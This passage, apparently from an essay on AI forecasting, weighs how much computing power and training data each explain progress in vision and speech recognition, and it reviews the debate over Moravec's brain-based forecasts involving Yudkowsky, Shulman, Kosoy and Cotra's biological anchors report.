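This is good evidence that computing power mattered for vision after 2012, but it is a correlation. Teams that can afford large networks may also have better engineers and newer methods, which could explain some of the improvement attributed to computation. Nearly half of the variation has some other cause. The relation also describes networks that already work, so it cannot show how much a faster computer would have helped the vision programs of 1976.

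### Labelled pictures and recorded speech

ImageNet networks mostly learn from the same 1.2 million labelled pictures, so comparing them shows little about how much the pictures contributed. AlexNet could not have learned a thousand categories without those pictures. The order of events does not separate their effect from that of computing power either, because ImageNet appeared in 2009, the same year that researchers reported moving deep networks onto graphics processors.

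Data and computing power are also hard to separate in principle. The computation needed to train a network grows with its number of adjustable settings multiplied by the number of examples. Thompson and colleagues argue that the settings must increase along with the examples, so ten times as much data takes at least a hundred times as much computation. A laboratory in 1990 would have lacked the computing power to use all of a million labelled pictures, and a network trained on AlexNet's processors with only a few thousand pictures would have learned little.

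In speech recognition, data seems to have mattered more than the computing power needed to run the program. Whisper Base recognizes speech in noise better than QuartzNet, probably largely because of the recordings it was trained on. Faster chips do not help people label pictures or transcribe recordings any faster, so a forecast based on hardware prices leaves out this work.

Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher who now evaluates AI models, agrees with Moravec. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) describes spending months at Oxford designing the structure of vision networks by hand. In early 2021, a simple system beat that work by using far more computation in the first stage of its training. Albanie walked around a park for an afternoon "in shock" and came back persuaded. This is one person's experience, but it is useful evidence because Albanie had invested months in the opposite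 approach.

Results from 2026 give less support to the idea that computing power was the whole explanation. In Patel and Han's experiments, better training text saved more computation than better designs did. ResVision improved models' scores on picture puzzles by changing only how the models received the picture. In the study of outlines, no network matched people.

### The dispute over Moravec's record

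Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, rejects the whole practice of dating AI from the brain. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues through an invented conversation with Moravec and later forecasters. The date of human-level AI, in his view, depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have
- how fast they learn about intelligence and algorithms
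- how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

Only the first appears on a graph, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. He also argues that if having as much computing power as a brain made it easy to do what the brain does, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to the vision and agility of a spider.

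The energy comparison is overstated for perception. Moravec had counted the instructions in working vision programs, so he knew something about how a computer would use its operations to see, but he had no such knowledge for the rest of the brain.

Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. Critics objected that the real Moravec never predicted this, because *Mind Children* gave that date only for a supercomputer with the brain's computing power. Some of the critics think forecasts of this kind, which mostly pointed to the 2020s or 2030s, have held up better than those from any other method. Yudkowsky agrees that Moravec was nearly right about the supercomputer, which arrived in 2008, but warns that a forecast with a wide enough range of dates can come true by coincidence.

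Speech recognition shows how a forecaster can be badly wrong about the computing power required and still name roughly the right decade. Microsoft's program matched human transcribers within the range of dates implied by 1% of Moravec's figure for the brain, but Whisper Base later matched human listeners in noise with less than a hundredth of that computing power. At the growth rates Moravec used, a hundredfold error moves the date by only seven to ten years.

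In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended giving computing power the leading role. Computing power had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few powers of ten. More computing power also helps indirectly, by allowing more experiments and making computation-heavy methods worth developing. He would include labour and time in a forecast too, but would put the most effort into computing power because it changes the most.

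Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, replied that knowledge grows even when the number of researchers stays steady, because they make discoveries every year. Kosoy asked whether the image classifiers used before deep learning could match modern ones if given the same training data and any amount of computing power. In Kosoy's view, each method improves with more power only within a certain range. If so, extra computing power in 1976 would have helped vision researchers most by letting them find out sooner which methods were not worth pursuing.

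Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the most elaborate forecast that Yudkowsky attacked. It gave a 50% chance of world-transforming AI by 2052, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky rejected the method but expected such AI sooner. A 2026 post on Alexander's blog, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, attributes the report's error to its estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress, which Cotra based on the only study she had, and describes the other inputs as more or less correct. If so, Cotra misjudged the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said was much harder to measure than computing power.
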